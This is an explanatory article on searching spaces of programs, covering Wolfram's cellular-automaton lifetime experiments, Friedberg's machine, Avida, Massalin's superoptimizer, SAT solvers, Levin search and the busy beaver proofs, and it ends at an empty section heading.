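# Searching a space of programs for one that meets a goal

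## What it means to search for a program

Program search is a way of getting a computer program without writing it. A person specifies a goal and a set of allowed programs. A computer then generates candidates, runs them, measures how well each one meets the goal and keeps those that do well. Researchers have used program search since the 1950s, on tasks ranging from finding four-line pieces of machine code to tackling open problems in mathematics.

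Stephen Wolfram's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* (2024) describes a small example that uses a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells that changes in steps. A rule table gives each cell's new colour from its present colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Wolfram used three colours, including white, which stands for empty. He began with the null rule, which turns every pattern white at the first step. He changed one randomly chosen entry in the table, started the automaton from a single red cell, and counted the steps until the row was white again. He kept the change if the pattern lasted at least as long as before, and reversed it if the pattern died sooner or never died. He repeated this until he had a table whose pattern grows and then dies after exactly 51 steps. He was selecting only for longer life, not for 51 steps in particular, and other runs ended at other numbers.

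### How a cellular automaton runs

With two colours the mechanism is small enough to follow by hand. Write 1 for black and 0 for white. A cell and its two neighbours can show eight combinations, so the rule table has eight entries, such as these:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

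In words, a cell turns black when exactly two of the three cells are black, and white otherwise.

Take as the starting row black, white, black, black, with nothing but white on either side. All cells change at the same moment, so every lookup uses the old row. The leftmost black cell has white on both sides (010) and turns white. The white cell next to it sits between two black ones (101) and turns black. The remaining two cells show 011 and 110, and both stay black. Just outside the pattern the white cells show 001 on the left and 100 on the right, and they stay white. Three more rounds of the same lookups finish the run:

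```
start    0 1 0 1 1 0
step 1   0 0 1 1 1 0
step 2   0 0 1 0 1 0
step 3   0 0 0 1 0 0
step 4   0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The pattern's lifetime, the number of steps before it dies out, is four. Under the null rule, the same start has a lifetime of one.

A single black cell would not work as a starting pattern here. If 001 or 100 gives black, the pattern spreads outward by a cell at every step and never dies. If both give white, the lone cell either vanishes at once or stays unchanged for ever. A third colour removes this restriction but makes the table longer. The table then has 27 combinations, and 26 of them can be changed, because an all-white neighbourhood has to stay white.

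### The parts of a search

Any search of this kind has four parts that a person has to choose: a program space, a score, a way of producing candidates, and a rule for which ones to keep.

The program space is the set of all programs the search may consider. For the two-colour automaton it contains 128 tables, since each of the seven entries can take two values. For Wolfram's three-colour automaton it contains 3^26, or about 2.5 trillion.

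The score measures how well a candidate meets the goal. Here it is the pattern's lifetime, and biologists call it fitness. The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate and returns its score, and its writer has to decide details that the goal doesn't specify. For example, watching a pattern for a finite time does not prove that it will last forever. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (Houghton, 2025), which builds on Wolfram's experiment, therefore uses a cutoff. Its evaluator treats a pattern as endless if the row repeats an earlier state or if anything remains after 3,000 steps, and gives it −1, the worst possible score. As a result, a rule whose pattern would have died at step 3,001 ranks below the null rule. Houghton accepts this because such rules are extremely rare and the cutoff limits the computation needed.

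Wolfram's procedure generates candidates by point mutation, which changes a single entry of a rule table or, more generally, a single element of a program. Each of the 26 entries in a three-colour table can change to either of two other colours, so every table has 52 possible point mutations. As already described, the procedure keeps a change if the lifetime is finite and no shorter than before.

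Other searches handle the same four parts differently. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) looks for the shortest sequence of processor instructions that computes a given function. Its program space is the set of instruction sequences, and it generates candidates by listing every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. Each candidate passes or fails according to whether its outputs match those of the original program on a set of test inputs, and the search stops at the first match. By contrast, AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), works on ordinary source code and uses a language model to write the changes. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs, the model alters some of the better ones, and the user typically supplies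 the evaluator.

### The score landscape

A score landscape is the space of programs together with each program's score, where two programs are neighbours if a single change turns one into the other. A search by small changes moves from neighbour to neighbour on this landscape. Wolfram credits the idea to Sewall Wright, one of the founders of population genetics, who spoke of a fitness landscape.

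The two-colour landscape is small enough to work out completely. From the starting row used above, 113 of the 128 tables give patterns that never die. Of the other fifteen, two give patterns that last one step, eight give two steps, four give three, and one, the table printed above, gives four. Three point mutations lead from the null rule to that table. Setting the entry for 101 to black raises the lifetime from one step to two, then setting 011 to black raises it to three, and setting 110 to black raises it to four. All seven possible point mutations of the resulting table give a worse result, because two shorten the pattern's life and five make it endless.

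The walk can also get stuck. Suppose it starts again from the null rule and first sets 111 to black. The lifetime stays the same, because the starting row never contains three black cells together and the entry stays unused. This is a neutral change, one that alters the program but not its score, and Wolfram's procedure keeps it. Setting 101 and 011 to black, as before, then brings the lifetime to three. The next change on the earlier, successful path was to set 110 to black, but with 111 also black, this produces a block of three cells that never goes away, so the procedure rejects it. None of the other six changes lengthens the lifetime either. The table is a local optimum, meaning that no single permitted change improves it, though a better table exists.

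A search that kept only improvements would end there, one step short of the best. One that also keeps neutral changes can get out by turning 111 back to white, a neutral change, and then setting 110 to black. Neutral changes can lead out of the trap as well as into it, so the choice between "longer" and "at least as long" in the rule for keeping a change matters more than it seems to.

Accepting mutations that leave the score unchanged matters in the three-colour case too. When Wolfram required every mutation to lengthen the pattern's life, he could get only one mutation away from the null rule. A single change to that rule can increase the score if the altered entry turns a lone cell of the first colour into the second colour, because the pattern then survives one extra step before it vanishes. Houghton's claim that no single change can increase the score is therefore slightly too strong.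 But Wolfram and Houghton agree that many of the table's entries are not used while the pattern is tiny, so changes to those entries accumulate without affecting the score until a later change makes several of them affect it at once.

The word "landscape" is misleading in two ways. A search can move in many more directions than a walker on a hill, since a three-colour table has 52 neighbours. And while the walker can see the next slope, the search usually has to run a neighbour to learn its height.

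### The rule and what it does

Wolfram borrows terms from biology, calling the rule table the genotype and the pattern it produces the phenotype. The table and the starting row determine every later cell, so one might expect that a person who has the table could predict the pattern.

A person can sometimes tell what a program will do without running it. The argument about 001 and 100, for example, shows that 96 of the 128 two-colour tables produce endless growth. Such shortcuts tend not to exist for more complex tables. Wolfram ran a set of three-colour rules for 100 steps and found several whose patterns gave no sign of what would come next. When he ran them longer, one settled into a repeating cycle after 388 steps, and two others died out, at steps 265 and 377. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no one can find its outcome much faster than by running every step. He presumes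 that most of these automata are irreducible, based on long experience with such systems and a general principle he proposes, but he does not prove it for each rule. With or without a proof, the evaluator in a search has to run each candidate, and whoever changes a table generally cannot foresee the effect.

The behaviour doesn't determine the program either. In one of Wolfram's runs, the pattern produced by the last rule used only 18 of the 26 entries in the rule's table. The other eight could each hold any of the three colours without changing any cell of the picture, so 6,561 different tables (3 to the power 8) produce exactly the same behaviour. A score computed from the behaviour is the same for all of them, so the table the search ends on depends on chance events during the run.

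The main ways of getting a program differ in how they deal with this gap between rule and behaviour. Someone who writes a program chooses each instruction for the effect they expect it to have. Someone who searches for a program chooses the space, the score and the way of changing candidates, and accepts whatever instructions score well. Someone who trains a neural network fixes its structure and lets a procedure adjust its numerical weights in small steps calculated to lower a score called the loss.

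### Dates and names

Richard Friedberg, a medical student at Harvard, simulated a small computer on an IBM 704 and made random changes to its instructions. He published "A Learning Machine" in 1958. The machine solved its problems, but he told The Harvard Crimson, in *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, that he was "not satisfied by the way it came about". *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reported several hundred thousand errors before the first success on a very simple task. Massalin's exhaustive search followed in 1987. Koza (1992), in *Genetic programming*, applied natural selection to whole programs. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram showed chains of cellular automata, each differing from the last by one random mutation, with no selection among them. He added selection in 2024. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) had already introduced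 FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an evaluator, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025.

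## Choosing the programs to search and the score to aim for

The program space and the score, two of the four parts of a search, depend closely on each other. A space may contain an excellent program that the score doesn't help the search find, and even a well-chosen score helps little in a space where almost every change breaks the program.

### How large a rule space is

For cellular automata, the size of the space follows from two numbers: the number of colours, k, and the range, r, which is how many neighbours on each side affect a cell's new colour. A neighbourhood has 2r + 1 cells. Each cell can have any of k colours, so there are k^(2r+1) possible neighbourhoods. The rule table has one entry for each of them, and each entry can hold any of the k colours. The number of tables is therefore

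k^(k^(2r+1))

With two colours and range 2, the neighbourhood has five cells, so each table has 2^5 = 32 entries and there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible tables. With three colours and range 1, each table has 3^3 = 27 entries and there are 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, possible tables. Fixing the all-white entry divides the total by k, the number of colours, which in the three-colour case gives the 2.5 trillion mentioned earlier.

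| Colours (k) | Range (r) | Entries | All tables | Tables with the all-white entry fixed | Point mutations of one table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 256 | 128 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 2.1 billion | 31 |
| 3 | 1 | 27 | 7.6 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 52 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 8.5 × 10^37 | 189 |
| 3 | 2 | 243 | 8.7 × 10^115 | 2.9 × 10^115 | 484 |

A computer that scored a million tables a second would take about a month to score all 2.5 trillion three-colour tables. Adding a fourth colour would raise the time to more than 10^24 years. The number of point mutations grows far more slowly, from 52 to 189, so a search that makes small changes remains practical in spaces too large for any computer to list.

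A person can also shrink a space by adding a condition. Wolfram often considered only tables that treat left and right alike, which cuts the two-colour, range-2 space from 2.1 billion tables to 524,288 and the three-colour space from 2.5 trillion to about 129 million. But the smaller space may leave out some of the best programs. The longest finite lifetime is 308 steps in the full two-colour, range-2 space and 65 among its symmetric tables.

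### Kinds of program space

Rule tables are one way to represent programs. The usual alternatives differ in what they can express and in how well they still work after a random change.

| Program space | What its programs can do | What a small random change does |
|---|---|---|
| Rule tables | Update a row of cells, sometimes with very elaborate results | Always leaves a table that runs, often with the same pattern as before |
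| Instruction sequences | Anything a computer can do, if the instructions include jumps and access to memory | Almost always breaks ordinary machine code, but does less harm in instruction sets designed for mutation |
| Expression trees | Formulas, or whole programs if the tree may contain conditions and loops | Leaves a valid expression if every operation accepts every value |
| Source code with a fixed skeleton | Whatever the open part can express in the programming language | Seldom leaves code that runs, unless whatever makes the change respects the language's grammar |

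Every possible rule table is a program that runs, and many changes to a table have no effect. For example, Wolfram's rule with eight unused entries has 52 point mutations. Each unused entry can change to two other colours, so 16 of those mutations leave the rule's picture unchanged.

Adami (1995), in *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, calls ordinary machine code brittle because almost none of the possible programs work, and a random change to a working one will most likely break it. He studied Tierra, a system in which the biologist Tom Ray had tried to remove this weakness by designing a new machine language. Its 32 instructions use all 32 possible five-bit patterns, so flipping any bit of an instruction gives another valid instruction.

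Ray also changed the way a program refers to its own parts. In ordinary machine code, a jump specifies a numbered location, and inserting one instruction shifts everything after it, so the jump lands in the wrong place. A jump in Tierra specifies a short pattern of instructions to look for, and the pattern moves along with the code around it. Mutation could then improve programs in Tierra, as the runs that Adami describes show. But those runs began with a hand-written program of 82 instructions that could already copy itself, and improving a program is easier than finding one from nothing.

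An expression tree stores a formula as nested operations. The formula x × x + 1 has the addition at the top, with the product on one branch and the number 1 on the other. Koza's genetic programming mutates such a tree by replacing a branch with a random new one, and combines two trees by exchanging branches. The result is always a formula, provided that the designer has defined a value for cases such as division by zero. The effect of a change depends on where in the tree it occurs. Turning the 1 into a 3 shifts every result by two, while replacing the product changes the shape of the function.

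When a person already knows how to write part of a program, they can fix that part as a skeleton and search only for the rest. In FunSearch, for example, the person writes the code that reads the problem and assembles the answer, and the search fills in one function. The skeleton makes the space much smaller, but it also rules out any solution that needs a different skeleton.

### Why Friedberg's machine did badly

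Friedberg's 1958 experiments combined a brittle program space with a score that gave almost no guidance. His simulated computer ran programs of 64 instructions, one in each numbered location. A typical task was to read two stored bits and put a 1 in a given place only if both were 1. After the computer ran a program, a second routine checked the answer and recorded success or failure. A learning procedure then used these results to choose the instruction for each location that was, in the words of Friedberg's summary, "most often associated with a successful result".

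The machine solved some very simple problems, but it took about a thousand times as long as drawing complete programs at random would have. This was partly because the score was pass or fail. A program with one wrong instruction failed in the same way as a program with sixty, so the score gave no sign of progress. Changing one instruction at a time made this worse. The neighbours of a failing program mostly fail too, often for the same reason, so the machine spent its trials on near-copies of programs that didn't work, while random drawing would have tried something different each time.

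Rating instructions separately was also a mistake. An instruction that copies a bit into location 12 is useful only if another instruction later reads location 12. An instruction's tally of successes averages over programs in which it helped, did nothing or did harm, so it is weak evidence of whether the instruction belongs in the program at hand. This is an example of the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which parts of a program deserve credit for its success.

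Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in the second part of *A Learning Machine*, modified the method, compared it with versions that did not score instructions, and concluded that scoring can help. The evidence is weak, because even the improved machine remained slightly slower than chance, and several of the changes may have helped only by making the search more random. Their finding that it helped to split a problem into parts and deal with them in order of difficulty is better supported. The machine's real successes with this approach did not use the scoring of instructions.

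Scoring the parts of a task separately can greatly reduce the number of trials a search needs. Suppose a random program has one chance in 300,000 of solving a task, and a larger task consists of two independent parts that are each this hard. If only the complete solution counts, both parts must be solved in the same trial, which takes about 300,000 × 300,000, or 90 billion, trials. If the score also shows when the first part is solved, the search can keep that part and needs only about 300,000 + 300,000, or 600,000, trials to solve both, even though it draws from the same programs.

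### Rewarding the steps on the way

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested this effect directly in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used Avida, a system where programs copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for processor time. Each population held 3,600 programs and began from an ancestor that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. The ancestor had 50 instructions, chosen from a set of 26 possible instructions.

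A program earned extra processor time, and so copied itself faster, if it read numbers and returned the result of one of nine logic functions. The hardest was EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they agree. For the inputs 0011 and 0101, the result is 1001. The only logic operation in the instruction set was NAND, which gives 0 if both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise, so the other functions had to be built from it. NOT takes one NAND, with the same number as both inputs, AND takes two, and EQU takes five. The reward doubled with each additional NAND a function required, from a factor of 2 for the simplest functions to a factor of 32 for EQU.

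In 50 populations, all nine functions earned a reward, and 23 of these populations evolved EQU. In another 50, only EQU earned a reward, and none of them evolved it. The second group failed even though it went through more different programs than the first. It went through more because its programs tended to stay shorter and copy themselves faster.

The result depends on which steps are rewarded. The eight simpler functions use the same building block as EQU, so a program that computes some of them already contains code that a few more changes can turn into EQU. Rewarding unrelated tasks might not have helped. But the experimenters did not need to know the exact route. Lenski and colleagues found that no particular intermediate function was essential, and that populations reached EQU by different paths. Someone designing a score may therefore only need to reward a range of plausible partial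 successes, without working out the order in which they will appear.

### Exact goals and open-ended ones

A score can reward partial success and still leave the search stuck just short of the goal. This happened when Wolfram changed the goal from the longest possible lifetime to a lifetime of exactly 50 steps. He scored each program by how far its lifetime was from 50, and kept any mutation that didn't increase that distance. Most of the 100 random sequences of mutations he tried with three colours got stuck at lifetimes near 50 without reaching it.

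Listing all the symmetric three-colour tables shows that many have the target lifetime of exactly 50, and that every lifetime up to 100 occurs. The first missing values are 129, 132 and 139. With four colours, most search runs reached exactly 50, though some took a long time.

The two goals differ in how many changes count as progress. Suppose the current pattern lives 48 steps. If longer is better, any finite lifetime above 48 is an improvement. If the goal is exactly 50, only lifetimes of 49, 50 and 51 are improvements, and once the pattern lives 49 steps, only a lifetime of 50 would improve on it.

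The distribution of lifetimes shows roughly how much this matters. Among symmetric three-colour rules, Wolfram found that the number of rules with lifetime T falls off roughly as T^−3.5. If that holds around 50, rules that live at least 50 steps are about twenty times as common as rules that live exactly 50. The same formula implies that rules that live exactly 100 steps are about one-eleventh as common as those that live exactly 50. This fits Wolfram's searches in the four-colour space, where the results spread more widely around the target lifetime as the target grew.

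A fourth colour helps because each table then has 189 neighbours instead of 52, and so more ways out of a dead end. Wolfram reports that enlarging the space always seems to help in his runs, but he has no proof of this. A larger space also contains more useless programs, and it helps only if the extra neighbours include enough good ones.

How hard a goal is to reach depends on how rare the programs that meet it are and whether a path of acceptable changes leads to them. Even an exact goal can be easy. When Wolfram asked for a pattern whose width was as close as possible to three times its height, the search often returned a trivial pattern with exactly that ratio. Wolfram says that no one yet has the tools to predict which goals this kind of search can reach, so people find out by trying.

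### Why an evaluator needs a step limit

All these scores assume that the evaluator can determine how long a pattern lives. If the pattern dies, the evaluator can measure its lifetime by running the rule until the row is empty. But the run never finishes if the pattern never dies, and no general method can determine in advance whether a pattern will die.

This is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. The proof that no program can answer it in every case goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Suppose there were a program H that takes any program and its input and always correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever". We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out what that program does when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H answers "stops" and stopping if H answers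 "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H answers about it, so H is wrong in this case and cannot exist.

Wolfram treats whether a pattern dies out as the same kind of question. The proof covers only methods that have to work for programs of every size. The three-colour space is finite, so it has a finite list of correct answers, but nobody knows a quick way to obtain that list. The evaluator can detect a pattern that repeats, as Houghton's does. If a pattern keeps changing without ever repeating, the evaluator can only run it for longer.

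So the evaluator needs a step limit, such as Houghton's cutoff at 3,000 steps, and any limit can be wrong. Wolfram sampled three-colour rules and found one whose pattern lives for 10,863 steps. Parts of the run look periodic and others look random, and nothing in them suggests that the pattern will die. He writes that a few thousand steps might have seemed a safe maximum before he found it, since the longest-lived of the 129 million symmetric rules lasts 2,194. Houghton's evaluator would reject the 10,863-step rule, even though it meets the goal exceptionally well.

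Another of Wolfram's patterns settles into a six-step cycle, but only after 7,129 steps. If an evaluator had stopped at 5,000 steps, both patterns would still have been active and not yet repeating, although one eventually dies and the other never does.

The halting problem also rules out calculating a safe limit from the size of the program. Suppose a formula gave, for every program size, a number of steps by which all the programs that ever stop have stopped. We could then write H by running the program for that many steps and checking whether it has finished. The longest finite running time therefore grows faster with program size than any computable formula. Finding the longest-running program of a given size that still stops is called the busy beaver problem, and Wolfram's search for long-lived patterns is a version of it.

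Raising the limit can also increase the computation with the square of the limit. In a range-1 automaton, a pattern can grow by one cell on each side at every step, so running it for L steps can mean updating about L × L cells. That is 9 million cells for a limit of 3,000 steps and 121 million for 11,000 steps, a limit just high enough to catch the 10,863-step rule. The evaluator has to do this work for every growing pattern it cannot recognise as endless, and endless patterns are common. In the two-colour, range-2 space, about 75 million of the 2.1 billion rules have finite lifetimes, so more than 96 per cent never die.

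### Checks before a run

Some of these problems show up before the search begins. The most basic check is whether a finite test can determine if a program meets the goal. A finite test can't generally determine whether a pattern never dies, but it can determine whether the pattern is still alive after 3,000 steps. That is a different goal, and whoever sets up the search should decide whether the difference matters. It also helps to run the evaluator on programs whose behaviour is already known, such as the null rule, a pattern that repeats and one that dies just after the limit. A program may still earn a high score through a gap in the test that these checks miss.

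Scoring every neighbour of the starting program shows whether the score rewards partial success. The null rule in the three-colour space has 52 neighbours. When the pattern starts from a single red cell, 46 of them leave its lifetime at one step, three raise it to two, and three make the pattern endless. This gives the search a little guidance, which is enough to begin with if it also keeps neutral changes. If the score only recorded whether a pattern lived exactly 50 steps, the null rule and all 52 neighbours would fail, and the search would have no guidance. Scoring distance from the target or rewarding simpler tasks on the way would fix this.

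The last check is the search's total running time, estimated by multiplying the time per evaluation by the number of candidates the search is likely to need. A million candidates take about 17 minutes at a thousandth of a second each, but almost two years at a minute each. If the estimate is too high, the search can use a low step limit for most evaluations and rerun for longer only the candidates that are still active at the limit and show no sign of repeating.

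## Trying every program in the space

The simplest search runs and scores every program in the space in a fixed order, keeping a record of the best so far. A two-colour, range-2 rule table has 31 free entries, which form a 31-digit binary number, so counting from 0 to 2^31 − 1 produces every table once. At a million tables a second, this takes about 36 minutes. The order does not affect the final result, so many computers can share the work.

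If a search tries every program in the space, the best one it finds is the best in the space, and if it finds none that meets the goal, the space contains none. Stopping after 99 per cent of the list establishes neither, because the remaining programs could include a better one. Both conclusions also require every score to be correct, which is hard to ensure when some programs may never stop.

### Complete counts for cellular automata

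Wolfram ran this search on all 2,147,483,648 of the two-colour, range-2 tables, starting each from a single black cell. The search, described in his Wolfram Institute essay, found the roughly 75 million finite lifetimes mentioned earlier. Most of these patterns die at the first step. Apart from the fixed all-white entry, that step uses only the five entries whose neighbourhoods contain exactly one black cell. If all five give white, the pattern dies whatever the other 26 entries hold, which accounts for 2^26, or about 67 million, tables. Only about 8 million tables give a pattern that survives the first step and dies later.

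No table has a lifetime of exactly 300 steps, which is easier to establish than the maximum of 308. Running every table for 300 steps is enough to rule out a lifetime of 300, but proving that 308 is the maximum also requires showing that every pattern still active at the step limit continues forever. Wolfram treats his list of long-lived rules as complete, but notes that, strictly speaking, the maxima are lower bounds.

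Of the 524,288 tables that treat left and right alike, 77,624 produce patterns that die out, but only 77 of those patterns are distinct. One of them, a single cell that vanishes at the first step, accounts for 65,536 tables. The other 12,088 tables produce the remaining 76. Tables that produce the same pattern differ only in entries that the pattern never uses. Longer-lived patterns tend to use more of the table, and in the full range-2 space almost all the long-lived ones use every entry. Wolfram found one exception, a pair of rules with a lifetime of 84 in which one entry makes no difference. The complete list also contains two symmetric patterns that his search, which starts from the null rule and makes small changes, never reaches.

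### Massalin's superoptimizer

Instruction sequences can be any length, so a search can never try them all. Massalin's superoptimizer tries shorter sequences first, so the first one that passes its test is as short as possible. Its best-known short result computes the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A C compiler compiled this function to nine instructions. Massalin reports that programmers typically need eight by hand, and that clever ones manage six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version for the Motorola 68020 processor, with no conditional jumps.

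The program uses two registers and a carry flag. Register d0 holds the input, x, and d1 ends up holding the answer. The carry flag is a bit that the processor sets to 1 when an addition carries, or a subtraction borrows, beyond the end of a register.

| Instruction | Effect | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add d0,d0 | Doubles d0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 14, carry 0 |
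| subx d1,d1 | Subtracts d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| negx d0 | Replaces d0 with 0 − d0 − carry | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −14, carry 1 |
| addx d1,d1 | Adds d1 and the carry to d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

Negative numbers have a 1 as their leftmost bit, and doubling pushes that bit into the carry flag. The second instruction gives −1 for a negative x and 0 otherwise, whatever d1 held before, because d1 minus itself is zero. The third instruction matters only for its effect on the carry flag, which is now 1 unless x was zero, because subtracting a nonzero number from zero requires a borrow. The last instruction combines the two results: −1 − 1 + 1 is −1 for a negative x, 0 + 0 + 0 is 0 for zero, and 0 + 0 + 1 is 1 for a positive x.

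Massalin's first version worked out a logical formula for each candidate's output and compared it with the formula for the original program. It checked about 40 candidates a second and was practical only for programs of up to three instructions. A later version ran each candidate on test inputs instead and checked 50,000 a second. For signum, the first three inputs were −1000, 0 and 456. These ruled out programs that always return the same answer, always return the same sign, or return their input. Candidates that passed then had to give the right answer for every number from −1024 to 1024.

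Those tests cover 2,049 of the roughly 4.3 billion values that a 32-bit register can hold, so a program that fails only on large numbers would pass. The tests leave out one risky input for the signum program, the most negative number, −2,147,483,648, so its result has to be checked by following the arithmetic. This number has a single 1 in its leftmost position, and doubling pushes that bit out and leaves zero. The third instruction still distinguishes this input from zero, because the carry is still 1 from the second instruction and forces a borrow. The program therefore returns −1, which is correct.

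Massalin had meant to check the surviving programs with the logical formulas, but for most interesting functions the formulas were too large to fit in memory. She inspected the short programs by hand instead and had not found an incorrect one by the time she published. There is stronger evidence that no shorter program works, because a single wrong output is enough to rule a program out. The minimum length depends on the instruction set. On the Intel 8086, three instructions are enough for signum, because one of them copies the sign of a number across a whole register.

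Five years later, Granlund and Kenner took up the technique in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (1992). They noted that hardly anyone had mentioned it since.

### Skipping programs without running them

Massalin's search reached programs of twelve instructions in several hours. At 50,000 programs a second, it could test roughly a billion in that time. Even six choices at each position would give more than two billion sequences of twelve instructions, and a real processor offers far more than six. Massalin therefore had to restrict the instruction set and skip most of the remaining sequences.

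The search kept a table of instruction sequences that do the same as a shorter one, and it skipped every program that contained one of them. For example, copying X to Y twice in a row has the same effect as copying it once. A program that contains the double copy cannot be the shortest, because removing one copy gives a shorter program that does the same job. Skipping these programs saves a great deal of work, since each forbidden pair of instructions rules out every longer sequence that contains it.

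An exhaustive search of rule tables can reduce its work in similar ways. Reversing left and right in a table mirrors its pattern and leaves the lifetime unchanged, so the search needs to run only one table from each mirrored pair. It can also start with blank entries and fill each one only when the run needs it, branching to try every possible colour. When a pattern dies, that run covers every table that shares the filled entries. For the symmetric range-2 tables, 77 runs would cover all 77,624 tables with finite lifetimes.

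The argument about 001 and 100 in the smaller two-colour space also works at range 2, where it applies to the entry for four white cells followed by a black one and to the mirror image of that entry. If either entry gives black, the pattern spreads for ever. Both give white in only a quarter of the tables, so the argument rules out 1.6 billion of the 2.1 billion tables without running any of them.

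### Handing the question to a solver

A satisfiability solver applies this kind of reasoning to the whole search. It takes conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds values that meet all the conditions or proves that none exist. To search for a program, a person writes the unknown parts of the program as variables and the goal as conditions on them.

For example, we can ask whether any two-colour, range-1 table gives a lifetime of exactly two steps when the starting row has a single black cell. Each of the table's seven free entries becomes a variable that is true if the entry is black. The pattern must still have a black cell after one step, so at least one of the entries for 001, 010 and 100 must be black. Every cell must be white after two steps.

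Suppose the solver tries black for 001. The pattern then spreads one cell to the left at each step and is still alive after the second step, which breaks the second condition, so 001 must be white. By the same reasoning, 100 must be white. The first condition then requires 010 to be black, but then the lone cell also survives the second step, so no table meets both conditions. The solver has established this for all 128 tables by considering three entries.

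The step that settled 010 is called unit propagation. When all but one of the options in a condition have failed, the last one must hold. *The wonderful world of SAT solvers* (2021), an introductory article in the student newspaper The Polytechnic, explains how solvers use unit propagation to reduce guesswork.

For instruction sequences, the variables describe which instruction is at each position and the value of every bit after each instruction. A person can start with a few test inputs and ask the solver for a program of, say, four instructions that handles them correctly. If the solver finds one, the person then asks it for an input on which this program and the original disagree. If no such input exists, the program is correct for every input, which Massalin's tests could not show. Otherwise, the person adds that input to the test inputs and asks for another program. Once no four-instruction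 program can handle all the inputs collected so far, none can handle every possible input, so the search moves on to five instructions.

Solvers can still be very slow. Many results in computer science assume the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that a basic form of the satisfiability problem takes exponential time in the worst case. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it. According to the Czech news report *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* (Root.cz), the time OpenAI's algorithm needs grows more slowly than exponentially but faster than any polynomial. OpenAI also published a computer-checked version of the proof. In his first reaction, Ryan Williams of MIT, who is helping to organise an independent review, told the news agency AFP that the result could lead to much more efficient computing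 but was still theoretical (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that needs no preset limit on the programs' length or running time. It applies to problems whose answers a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a number. In round k, the search runs all programs of l bits, for each l up to k, for 2^(k−l) steps each, and checks any answers they produce. Short programs therefore get more time than long ones, and every program that stops eventually gets enough time to finish. A program that never stops can't block the search, because it gets only a limited number of steps in each round.

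If no program is the beginning of a longer one, round k takes at most 2^k steps in total. A program of l bits that needs t steps, including the check, finishes in the first round in which 2^(k−l) is at least t. All the rounds up to and including that one take fewer than 4 × 2^l × t steps. The search therefore takes at most 2^l × t steps, up to a constant factor that also covers the work of switching between programs.

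Searching for a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes 2^20 × 1,000 steps, or about a billion. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish in about one second. For a 100-bit program with the same running time, the search takes 2^100 × 1,000 steps, or about 1.3 × 10^33, and the same computer would need about 40 million billion years. Adding one bit to the program's length doubles the search time, as does doubling the program's running time.

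The bound matters in theory because 2^l depends only on the program. If the fastest method for factoring numbers is a 100-bit program, Levin's search is slower by the same factor of about 10^30 however large the numbers become. The search finds a correct answer without anyone knowing which program will produce it, but it runs forever if no program does. It also never shows that the program it found is the best.

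### The fifth busy beaver number

A search for the best program has to rule out every other candidate, including those that never stop. The busy beaver problem shows how much work this can take for Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Each machine has a small number of states and a table that determines, for each state and symbol, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The fifth busy beaver number is the most steps that a machine with five states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape.

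In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the fourth number, predicted that no one would ever prove this was the maximum. An online collaboration called bbchallenge completed a proof in 2024. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but the proof has to deal with only 181,385,789 (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*). Most of the reduction comes from filling a table entry only when a run reaches it, as with the cellular automata above. The enumeration also skips machines that differ from one already counted only in the names of their states.

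The machines that halt were easy to handle because a computer can run them to the end. But a machine still running after 47,176,870 steps might halt later, and ruling that out requires a proof. The collaborators wrote programs called deciders, each of which can prove that certain kinds of machines never halt. Most deciders look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, contains none in which the machine halts, and has no step leading out. The earlier argument about spreading patterns has the same form. If a table makes the left edge spread, every row with a black cell leads to another row with a black cell, so the row never becomes empty.

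No single decider can work for every machine, because it would solve the halting problem. The collection of deciders left 13 machines that needed individual proofs. One of them eventually settles into a loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, far too many to run one by one. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the whole argument, including that the enumeration missed no machine. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports that contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, another such program, in July 2026, and that Anthropic's Claude did much of the work.

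### The sixth number in 2026

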